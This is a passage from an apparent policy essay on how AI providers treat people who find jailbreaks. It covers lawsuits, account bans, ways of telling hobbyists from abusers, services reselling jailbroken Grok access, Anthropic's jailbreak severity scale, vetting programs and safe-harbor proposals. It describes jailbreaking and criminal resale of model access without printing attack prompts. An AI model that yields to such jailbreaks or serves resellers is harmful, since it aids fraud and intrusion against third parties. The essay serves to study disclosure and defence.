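Gamero-Garrido, Savage, Levchenko and Snoeren complained that the evidence for a chilling effect consisted mostly of famous cases, and they looked for firmer evidence in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017). They asked a range of companies for explicit permission to test their products and checked whether the answer depended on who was asking. They also surveyed researchers about their fears and their experience of legal threats. Asking for permission is a useful test because a company can praise outside research in public and still refuse a particular person. It would take little effort to repeat the test with AI providers.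 A professor and a hobbyist could each ask for written permission to try jailbreaks on an ordinary account, and compare the replies.

Like the threat of a ban, the threat of a lawsuit probably deters reporting more than searching, because a report identifies the person. If a researcher thinks a report has a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit, and expects a lawyer to cost $50,000 if that happens, the expected cost of reporting is $500. If the company's paid programs don't cover the finding, the company offers nothing in return, and the researcher may prefer to keep quiet or post the method anonymously. The threat does little to deter a seller who uses a false name in a country that doesn't enforce American judgments.

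Legal threats can therefore deter the people a provider most wants to hear from. They may also make a hobbyist with a job and a mortgage hesitate to post a universal jailbreak under a real name. The provider benefits from that only if the hobbyist doesn't post it under another name and nobody else finds it.

### What a court order achieves after publication

A court can order someone to take down a published method, but people who have already read it will still know it. In January 2011 George Hotz, a well-known hacker, published a secret key that let owners of Sony's PlayStation 3 run software Sony had not approved. Sony sued him that month under the CFAA, the DMCA and other laws, although he had worked on his own console. A judge soon ordered him to stop distributing the key and hand over his computers.

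By then other people had copied the key to many places. In February a Twitter account that Sony used for advertising reposted the key by mistake after another user sent it to the account. Sony and Hotz settled in the spring. He accepted a permanent ban on such work on Sony's products without admitting wrongdoing. The lawsuit stopped Hotz, at least on PlayStations, but it did not make the key secret again.

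Suing Hotz also made Sony a target. The hacker collective Anonymous attacked the company's websites in April and gave the lawsuit as its reason. Later that month intruders stole data from about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts, but nobody has shown that they were responding to the lawsuit.

The same problem arose with iPhones on June 18, 2026, when the security company Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a method of taking control of iPhones with certain older chips, along with working code. Apple can't fix the underlying flaw with an update because it is in memory that can't be changed after the chip is made. Paradigm Shift said it had coordinated the publication with Apple.

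Magnet Forensics, which makes tools for getting into locked phones, brought the lawsuit. It claims that a former contractor, Mario Del Gaudio, had worked on the same method for Magnet in secret before joining Paradigm Shift. Magnet says that Paradigm Shift ignored several demands to remove the material, according to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026). Magnet objected that publication had alerted Apple and made the method less valuable to Magnet's customers, as iPhoneAddict's *Faille usbliter8 et jailbreak iPhone* explains. So Magnet wanted the flaw kept secret partly to prevent Apple from learning of it.

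Magnet filed its suit on July 7, and Paradigm Shift had removed the post and code by July 23, five weeks after publishing them. *La faille boot ROM usbliter8 des puces A12 et A13 d’Apple déclenche* (Martin, 2026) reports that the court had granted a preliminary injunction. *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (MacRumors, 2026) says only that Paradigm Shift took the post down after Magnet sued. Magnet also asked the court to have material based on the post removed from other platforms, which suggests that it expected copies to exist. The order may still have helped Magnet, because latecomers have to find a copy and decide whether to trust it.

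Anthropic blocked the technique in the Amazon report within about two weeks, so if a court order took five weeks, a provider that sued over a published jailbreak might well have a fix first. Sony and Magnet had more reason to sue, since nobody could easily change the hardware that people already owned. An AI provider is in a similar position only with a model that people have downloaded, or with a jailbreak so general that the provider's classifiers keep missing variations of it.

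Trade-secret law would also be hard to use against most jailbreakers. The plaintiff has to show that it took care to keep valuable information secret and that the defendant obtained or revealed it improperly, for example by breaking a duty of confidence. US law doesn't treat independent discovery as improper. Someone who works out a jailbreak alone by trying prompts has no duty of confidence, but a participant in a private bounty takes one on by signing the non-disclosure agreement. If both published the same method, the provider would have a better case against the bounty participant, which might discourage careful researchers from signing.

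### Could providers sue only sellers and thieves?

Providers can reply that they don't want to sue researchers and can reserve lawsuits for people who steal credentials or sell jailbroken access. The record so far mostly supports them. Microsoft sued a group that allegedly did both. Companies in neighbouring fields have also won against sellers. WhatsApp obtained a permanent order barring the spyware maker NSO Group from targeting its users, although the judge cut the punitive damages from $167.3 million to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The game company Bungie won $63,210 from a jury and almost $4.4 million in arbitration against AimJunkies, which sold cheating software, TorrentFreak's *Bungie’s Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation* reports.

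A seller is also a more practical target because they have income to lose and a storefront that can be closed. A researcher who works from a paid account in their own name can see that these cases have little to do with them. A company that sues only sellers could probably keep most of the deterrence it wants without frightening many others.

Companies' legal arguments can be broader than the cases they bring. Microsoft could have based its copyright claim on the stolen keys alone, but it also argued that getting past its content filters was unlawful. That would apply equally to a student with a paid account. If the defendants never answer, a judge may accept this argument without hearing the other side. Microsoft has won by default before, in *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, where the court found that Microsoft had established its claims, including one under the CFAA. One trial court's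 default judgment doesn't bind other courts, but a company's lawyers could still quote it in a threatening letter.

Researchers also have to guess whether a company's restraint will last. New managers may take a different view, and the company may treat a researcher whose findings lose it a large contract differently from one who reports something minor. A provider's restraint also does not bind others who have a reason to sue, as Paradigm Shift learned after coordinating with Apple. A provider could remove part of the doubt by promising in advance not to sue. Even without that promise, it can sue only over the stolen key or the resold account and leave the jailbreak out of the claim.

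## How can a provider tell a researcher or hobbyist from an abuser?

A provider that wants to ban or sue only abusers must first recognize them, often from little more than a chat log and an email address. Knowing who looks for jailbreaks and why can help, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from people who agreed to talk about it.

### Who looks for jailbreaks

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). They first approached the people who posted most about these attacks online, then asked each for more names. Many interviewees worked in research or software, but the group also included an artist, a game designer and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

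Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described getting trapped for an hour or two in something he hadn't meant to try. Many also worried about what the technology might do, and one wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive didn't have it under control. Some enjoyed the attention online or hoped to get hired. None admitted to wanting to hurt anyone or break the law.

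Yet a provider reading the participants' logs might have been alarmed. Several played games in which the goal was to get a model to produce something forbidden, such as a methamphetamine recipe, ideas for crimes or ways to evade tax. One participant set these challenges for friends and family.

The study can't show what share of jailbreakers are abusers. As the researchers acknowledge, people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview. They also studied only people who shared their work openly, and defined the activity as non-malicious. One of the three authors had also been an interviewee. Models from 2022 were much less useful to criminals than current ones, so fewer criminals had a reason to be interested.

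Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the Open Measures report on jailbreak communities, told IT Brew that by 2026 jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem with its own division of labor. People find, improve and sell jailbreaks on 4chan, Discord and Telegram. They also advertise on X and link from there to Discord groups, though Aliapoulios called this partly a subjective impression. A provider that finds a user in one of these groups learns little about that user's intentions, because people who only enjoy the puzzle gather in the same places as people who sell the results.

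Kriminal.ai, the chatbot that resells jailbroken access to Grok, is an example of criminal abuse. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, it charges $12.99 to $99 a month and offers to help users write exploits and invent false identities. The researchers found Grok named in the site's code as its main engine, and the chatbot also identified itself as Grok. The code lists Claude too, but Todd points out that nothing else confirms this or shows how the operators obtained access.

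Kriminal.ai, a service built for criminals, advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. Nobody has verified these figures. At the site's usual price of ten cents each, the messages would have brought in about $1,840. If the figures are roughly right, many customers were probably curious visitors who tried a few questions and left, so even this service's users may not all be abusers.

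### Evidence in the chat log

The subject of a request is the most obvious evidence of what a person wants. Anthropic sorts hacking requests to Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited, while developing an exploit is high-risk dual use because security professionals do it every day. But Anthropic notes that defenders also regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as copying data out of a network. And an abuser may need only a polite email that appears to come from a bank.

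Details about a real target reveal more about a user's intent than the subject of the request does. Someone testing whether a jailbreak works can use an invented company, so a log that names a real hospital's servers is more worrying. It still isn't proof of abuse, because hospitals hire people to attack their servers as a security test. A provider could ask the account holder for the hospital's written permission.

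Users may also state a purpose, but anyone can make one up. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* gave 27 models dangerous requests in three versions, in which the user wanted to cause harm, gave no particular purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. If a provider treated "I am a researcher" as evidence of good faith, abusers would soon type it, while hobbyists might not think to.

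Repeated attempts are often a sign of testing, even though they look suspicious. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 challenge averaged hundreds of chat interactions each, and most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attack. An abuser who has bought a working method may need only one attempt. A rule that flags accounts for hundreds of failed attempts will therefore catch many people who are searching for jailbreaks, but miss some abusers who already have a working one.

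The person's behavior after the first success is probably more informative. A tester will often try the method on unrelated subjects to see how far it extends, whereas an abuser is likely to keep asking about one project. This distinction fails with resellers, because their customers ask about many subjects at all hours, which can make a reseller's account look like that of an unusually thorough tester.

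The provider can sometimes find out whether anyone used the output. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes banning accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. Its operators had ChatGPT write batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. OpenAI could match the posts to ChatGPT's output because the posts were public. A phishing email goes to a private inbox, so a provider may never learn that somebody sent it.

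Researchers also use the output they get from jailbreaks, and one who asks for malicious code may run it on a spare computer to check that it works. It therefore matters who the output affected. In the interview study, one participant saw little harm in a rude answer that only the person who provoked it would read, but real harm in tricking a public chatbot into insulting others. This distinction helps with rude answers and explicit fiction, but less with a nerve agent recipe, which is dangerous even if only one person has it.

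### Delay, resale and affiliation

A quick report suggests good faith, but a slow one may have an innocent explanation. Most of the interviewed jailbreakers kept no orderly record of their prompts or results, so they might need a week just to reproduce a jailbreak. An abuser might use a method for a month and report it only once they suspect the provider has noticed.

The provider should look at what the person did with the jailbreak before they reported it. Suppose one user gets a forbidden answer, stops, and reports the method three weeks later. Another collects 400 answers about breaking into a particular company and reports the method the next morning. The second user reported much sooner, but the provider has more reason to suspect them of abuse.

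Selling access to strangers is strong evidence of abuse, because the seller profits from whatever the buyers do. Criminals have sold this kind of access for some time. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes a tool built on Grok that somebody posted on the criminal forum BreachForums in February 2025. An advertisement alone is weaker evidence, because some sellers may have been swindling other criminals. Much of the early jailbreak trade was unverified and often didn't work, according to Stevens in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*. Selling a finding to a legitimate buyer such as 0DIN is not the same kind of evidence as selling access to strangers.

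ThreatDown notes that even when a service like Kriminal.ai works, each of its suppliers sees only part of the business. The payment company handles a cryptocurrency payment without knowing what it was for. An AI provider could find the reseller's account by subscribing to the service, sending an unusual message through it and searching its own logs for the same words.

A provider can check a university post or a job at a security firm, and either one shows that the person has a reputation to lose. But criminals steal employees' accounts, and even an honest company can employ someone who abuses the model. Many harmless people also have no such affiliation. Of the 28 people in the interview study, two had finished only high school, one had dropped out of community college and one gave their education as self-taught.

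Together, these weaknesses can make a hobbyist look worse than an abuser. For example, a pseudonymous 19-year-old warehouse worker might spend three nights getting a model to explain how to make methamphetamine, just for amusement, then post a cropped screenshot and report nothing. A man with a registered consultancy might promptly report a minor jailbreak and keep a much better one for breaking into companies. The warehouse worker looks worse on subject, repetition, reporting and affiliation. The provider would identify the consultant as an abuser only by finding his victims, unless its rules gave him a reason to reveal his purpose.

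### When does asking for money become extortion?

It is reasonable for a finder to ask "Do you pay for these?", because companies advertise that they do. The question becomes a threat when the finder offers not to cause some harm in exchange for money. Uber's handling of a 2016 data theft shows what can happen when a company treats such a threat as a bounty report.

In November 2016 two men used stolen login details to copy records on about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers, including roughly 600,000 driver's license numbers. They emailed Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, and demanded a six-figure payment. Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its HackerOne bug bounty, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The men signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

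The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified in that investigation shortly before the email arrived. He did not tell the commission about the new theft, which Uber's new management made public a year later. The two men pleaded guilty to an extortion conspiracy in 2019. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

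The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a crime, and the verdict doesn't make it illegal to pay a bounty. His defenders could point out that the deal apparently kept the stolen records off the market, and that Uber identified the men and got them to sign again under their real names. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025, rejecting the argument that Uber could authorize the men's access afterward by signing an agreement with them. A company can forgive someone who broke its rules, but this ruling suggests that it can't turn a past intrusion into authorized testing.

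A jailbreaker usually has a method but no stolen records, so it is harder to tell extortion from disclosure. Suppose somebody writes, "I've found a jailbreak. What do you pay? I'm posting it on Friday." This might be a threat, or it might be a clumsy attempt at coordinated disclosure with a very short deadline. The provider can ask whether the finder would still publish after being paid. If so, Friday is a disclosure deadline; if not, the finder is asking for money to keep quiet.

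Bounties with secrecy clauses also pay for silence, but the company makes the offer, sets the price in advance and lets the finder decline. In Uber's case, the thieves set the price, and the company completed the bounty paperwork afterward.

### Why a good test still flags mostly the wrong people

Even if a provider combined all this evidence into a fairly accurate test, the test could flag more innocent people than abusers, because abusers may be rare. As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 accounts have used a jailbreak and 2% of them belong to abusers. The test catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

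| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusers | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The test flags 670 accounts, and only 180 of them, or 27%, belong to abusers. A provider that automatically banned every flagged account would ban 490 researchers and hobbyists and still miss 20 abusers. Most of the flagged accounts belong to researchers and hobbyists because that group is very large, so even a small error rate produces many false flags.

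The share of flagged accounts that belong to abusers depends heavily on how common abusers are. If abusers made up 1% of all accounts, only 15% of flagged accounts would be theirs, compared with 82% if they made up 20%. No study gives the true share, and it probably differs greatly between a forum for explicit fiction and a Telegram channel that sells hacking tools, so a provider can't expect a test to be equally reliable in both.

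In the main example, the provider makes about 2.7 mistaken bans for every abuser it bans. That could be acceptable if each abuser was close to making a biological weapon, but it would be absurd if they were writing rude jokes. The calculation assumes that a ban stops an abuser. If half of them switch to spare accounts, the provider makes about 5.4 mistaken bans for each abuser it stops.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of wrongful bans. If staff reviewed the 670 flagged accounts and were as accurate as the first test, they would confirm 162 abusers and about 25 others, so 87% of the people they then banned would be abusers. At 20 minutes per account, the review would take one person about six weeks. But this works only if the reviewers make different mistakes from the test, and a reviewer who reads the same log may be misled by the same alarming question. Reviewers can get new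 information by asking the account holder for an explanation or looking for a real victim.

A test like this could justify an automatic, easily reversed step, such as blocking the dangerous answer or pausing one function until someone reviews the account. Permanent bans need stronger evidence, but a provider can automate them too when innocent users almost never produce that evidence, as with the stolen keys in the Storm-2139 case. Whatever the evidence, the notice should explain more than log4j's did.

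### Grading the jailbreak instead of the person

A provider can judge how dangerous a jailbreak is without knowing what its finder wanted. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale takes this approach, though it covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

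To place a jailbreak on the scale, Anthropic adds up its scores on four measures:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is 4, for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. A jailbreak that scores zero here is automatically CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of different hacking tasks or targets it works on. One that works on a single software flaw scores zero.
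- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill a person needs to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

The total sets a minimum level. Anthropic may raise it, for example when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, in the company's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many hacking tasks is CJS-4, and help with an attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

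A jailbreak's severity level can change over time. Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Anthropic wants AI companies and governments to have a common way of describing such risks. The finder's motives hardly matter for that purpose, since a company needs to fix a jailbreak equally fast whether a student or a ransomware seller discovers it. But this means the company can't use the score to decide whom to ban, because a harmless student may find a CJS-4 jailbreak while a committed criminal may rely on a CJS-1.

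Discoverability is a partial exception. A method scores zero on that measure if "a trusted reporter" keeps it confidential, so Anthropic has to decide whether it trusts the person before it can finish the score. A pseudonymous hobbyist may keep the method just as secret and still not get the zero. If Anthropic ever based rewards on the scale, it would need to leave this measure out, because a finder who published would score higher, and so earn more, than one who reported quietly.

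### Vetting people in advance

Anthropic and OpenAI also vet some security workers in advance and relax certain safeguards for those they approve. OpenAI's program, Daybreak (also called Trusted Access for Cyber), added Blue and Red tiers on August 10, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three that October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

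| Level of access | Work it is meant for | Who may apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | Paid access, identity or business check, description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | Stricter security controls and proof of expertise, such as an accreditation |
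| Anthropic, Specialized | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work, such as code review and malware analysis | Organizations and individuals | For individuals: age 18 or over, paid plan, identity check, physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | Separate approval and stronger verification |

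Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent redacted report or client reference. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's individual applicants show government identification through a company called Persona, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device.

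These programs should reduce the number of people who jailbreak a model just to do their jobs. A penetration tester with Red Team access has less need to trick Claude, and a provider has somewhat more reason to suspect someone without that access who attempts the same work. But companies can't know what a person will do next just from verifying their identity and work. By default, Anthropic requires approved users to let it store their data so that it can keep watching for misuse.

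Approval doesn't permit jailbreaking either. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full, and the program changes only the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to test the biological ones.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for the level that covers exploit development, however experienced they are. OpenAI has made a few exceptions for Red, but nobody can apply for one. Anthropic excludes people on its free plan. OpenAI turns away anyone under 18 and doesn't offer the program in every region. People who need to keep their names private, perhaps because their government dislikes their work, would have to hand over a passport.

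Other applicants can't find out why they were rejected. OpenAI tells them that its support staff can't overrule a decision or describe the checks behind it. It has also admitted to a technical error in its verification process, after which it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of success.

One user reported in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they had passed the identity check but were still refused, although Anthropic's program had accepted them instantly. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi described himself as a certified bug bounty hunter and said his verification kept failing and restarting. Two complaints can't show how common such problems are. But if one company accepts someone another rejects, a provider would be unwise to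 treat a failed application as a sign of bad intent.

Vetting helps hobbyists least, because both companies ask applicants what security work they plan to do. Someone who just enjoys beating safeguards can't truthfully describe any.

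## Would a promise not to punish change what researchers do?

A provider that vets people has to decide whom to trust before they start testing. It could instead publish conditions and promise not to punish anyone who meets them, including hobbyists with no employer to vouch for them. Software companies have long promised not to sue people who meet such conditions. People who find jailbreaks also need a promise that their accounts won't be closed, because a provider can close an account far more easily than it can win a lawsuit.

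### The 2024 proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise both a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their testing as authorized under the CFAA, give up claims under the DMCA's rule against circumvention, and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. Under the technical safe harbor, it would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts and would reinstate people it had suspended by mistake.

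The promises would cover research into any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, so jailbreaks would count. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or accessing other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to share the decision about who qualifies. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance, give them access through its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study Meta's social media data. An independent reviewer could also hear appeals from people whose accounts a company had suspended.

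In a version that combines these ideas, researchers register a project before they start, with their name, affiliation, API key, topics and timeline. If the company later flags the account, its staff check whether the institution is recognized, whether the forbidden requests match the registered topics, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If the staff are still worried, they can suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. The researcher can then appeal, with a decision due within about 30 days.

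If account A in the earlier example belonged to a doctoral student who had registered, the provider might have cleared her in an afternoon. A hobbyist who likes puzzles would have no institution or project to register, so under this version of the proposal the provider could still suspend the account, as it does now.

### What companies have changed

When Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors mainly for conventional security research. Cohere allowed adversarial testing if people reported the results, but made no explicit legal promise. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbor. The researchers found an appeals process for suspended users only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

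They also knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during work in the public interest, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. In one case that was already public, Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, while he was investigating whether its image generator plagiarized existing work. Suspensions without refunds could soon cost a person hundreds of dollars, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

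The evidence that such suspensions discourage research comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, who described people choosing tamer subjects, waiting to see what happened to others, or sharing findings only with close contacts. Researchers who fear suspension may therefore neither report nor publish a jailbreak. The authors acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who never started such research, so it may understate the problem. They were also campaigning for a safe harbor, and may have more easily remembered cases that supported it.

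The paper accompanied an open letter asking companies to adopt the two promises. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", according to the post announcing the letter on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. It was still unclear which activities this covered. The researchers emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy and got no answer.

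Since then, Anthropic and Google have also introduced appeals, and Anthropic and OpenAI have opened the bounties for universal jailbreaks. But the researchers' main complaint still applies to Anthropic. In 2024 they objected that the company reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge a person's good faith, and Anthropic used the same words in its public bounty policy of May 2026. The company does say it will generally presume good faith if a person follows its rules.

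In 2025 Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals more with what happens to a report after somebody sends it. They proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, which would record the system and version, the behavior, the policy it violates, and how serious and common the problem is. A company that receives many reports could sort these forms faster than free-form emails. A dated form would also help a finder prove that they came forward before the company traced them.

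The group also wanted a shared center to pass reports to every affected company, much like the clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave later proposed. The FLARE-AI reporting tool is a step toward such a center.

### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026, HackerOne launched a safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt as standard text (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

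Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company exempts good-faith AI research, "on a limited basis", from terms of service that would interfere with it. The company also promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technological measures that protect the AI system. If someone else sues them, the company will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

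The definition of good faith covers testing for "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a model for fun and then reports the method could probably meet this test, since it concerns how they use what they learn, but someone who only wants to show off the trick probably couldn't.

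HackerOne's text doesn't mention jailbreaks, but its definition seems broad enough to include them, and a classifier could count as a technological measure. The promise about bypassing such measures applies only to an AI system "in scope", so a company that adopted the text and excluded jailbreaks from its bounty could argue that it never promised to protect people who find them. The company could remove this doubt by adding one sentence.

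Withholding a finding unless the company pays may put a person outside the definition, much as it does under Anthropic's public bounty rules.

The protection is also limited to research on the company's own systems that the person reports to the company while the program is active. Somebody who sells a jailbreak to 0DIN would be protected only if a report from 0DIN counted as theirs. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a post by a security vendor, found that 135 of the 590 HackerOne programs visible to one researcher account had paused submissions. It is unclear whether a paused program would still count as active.

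HackerOne's text contains no explicit promise to keep the researcher's account open. A company could hardly ban someone for breaking terms it had exempted them from, but it might have other grounds, such as OpenAI's catch-all rule on use that could cause harm. The technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed would better protect researchers from losing their accounts.

No major AI developer is publicly known to have adopted the text. HackerOne named no adopters at launch, and Anthropic, which it listed as a customer, had left the field blank in May 2026. CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment but got no reply before publication. OpenAI has run a bounty through Bugcrowd, a competing platform, with its own safe harbor for vulnerability research.

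HackerOne's older standard for ordinary security research, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, gives some idea of how quickly companies might adopt the new one. It came out in 2022, and by May 2026 about 29% of the programs pwnkit counted had adopted it. Others can't easily check that count because pwnkit keeps the underlying data private. Anthropic's old disclosure program had the Gold Standard. The public bounty that replaced it relies on Anthropic's own wording, and the Gold Standard field in its HackerOne record is also blank.

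### Legal protection for outside evaluators

In the EU, companies can make a similar promise under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Technical retaliation presumably includes a ban.

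Evaluators lose the protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks). The company can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons that the company can't yet block would probably qualify.

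The promise appears to cover only evaluators whom a company has selected under its published criteria, so it does little for someone who finds a jailbreak uninvited. The Code is also voluntary. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused.

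US law gives outside testers less protection. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who report serious dangers and lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't stop a company from banning or suing an outside tester. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research, but that AI safety research did not yet have the same support.

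### Three people with the same jailbreak

Suppose Ruth, Tom and Piotr independently find the same universal jailbreak on a Monday. Ruth emails the provider that evening. Tom plans to write a report at the weekend, but the provider traces his account on Thursday. Piotr posts the method on X within the hour and sends the provider a link. The table shows how each would fare if the provider had accepted the terms in the left column.

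| Terms | Ruth reports first | The provider traces Tom first | Piotr publishes the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | No lawsuit; the account is safest if she registered beforehand | Good protection if he registered; otherwise the provider may suspend him | No protection |
| HackerOne's AI statement | No lawsuit or referral; no explicit promise about her account | Unclear, and none until he reports | Unclear, but the provider could say he failed to avoid harm |
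| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | Protected if she is a selected evaluator | Protected if he is a selected evaluator | No protection, since he skipped the disclosure procedure |

Ruth gets the best protection, but, as with a reward, the promise makes a difference only if she would otherwise have kept quiet.

Tom is harder to judge because, if he reports on Friday, he may have always intended to or may be trying to escape a ban. HackerOne sets no deadline for reports, so he could argue that a late one still qualifies. A provider could settle this by promising a grace period of, say, 14 days after a person's first successful jailbreak, during which a report counts even if the provider traced them first. Abusers would get the same 14 days, so the provider would still need to check what Tom asked for in the meantime.

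The promise would persuade Piotr only if he is willing to wait. If he wants an audience today, protection that requires 90 days of silence is of little use to him. But if he published because he expected the provider to ignore him, as he may have, a guaranteed publication date might change his mind. Anthropic's public bounty has no such date. Finders must wait for the company's written confirmation, which could leave them waiting indefinitely.

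### Would abusers claim protection?

Abusers could call themselves researchers and claim the protection. Longpre and colleagues reply that eligibility depends on what a person did, which the company or a court can examine afterward. Someone who ignored the disclosure rules or used the output to commit a crime wouldn't qualify.

This answer works well for lawsuits, because a company can investigate before it sues. It works less well for bans, because an abuser can do harm while the provider investigates. To limit that harm, a provider can reserve the right to suspend an account temporarily when someone may be in danger, and promise a quick review. Even a short suspension could badly disrupt the work of the doctoral student whose experiment is running that night, but she would at least get her account back.

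The provider can also limit the promise to the testing needed to demonstrate a flaw. Anthropic's public bounty already forbids people from exploiting a flaw more than they reasonably need to in order to prove it exists. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, a person who collected 400 answers about breaking into a particular company would lose the protection, even if they reported the method quickly.

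Such a rule would not catch the consultant in the earlier example, who reports a minor jailbreak and secretly keeps a better one. The promise should therefore protect only the reported work, not the whole account. If the provider later found that he had used the second method to break into companies, it could still ban him for that.

Without a safe harbor, careful researchers avoid flaws that abusers explore anyway. Abusers already ignore the terms of service, so they gain less from a safe harbor than researchers do.

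### Who decides what good faith means?

A provider that is the only judge of good faith can take back its promise when a finding embarrasses it. It may never do so, but a finder has to estimate the likelihood before reporting. Suppose staying silent carries a 10% risk of a ban, as in the earlier example. A finder who puts the risk of a ban from reporting at 5% will then see reporting as safer, while another who reads the same promise but puts the risk at 20% will see silence as safer.

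Anthropic's public bounty policy offers some reassurance because the company applies the rules in force when a person disclosed the flaw, so it can't use later, stricter rules against an old report. But the current rules already let Anthropic decide who acted in good faith.

HackerOne advises organizations and researchers who disagree about good faith to look to common best practices in security research. These practices are well established for software, but they give less guidance on questions such as how many dangerous answers a person may collect to show that a jailbreak is universal. HackerOne also tells AI researchers to contact the company before doing anything borderline, which helps only if the company replies.

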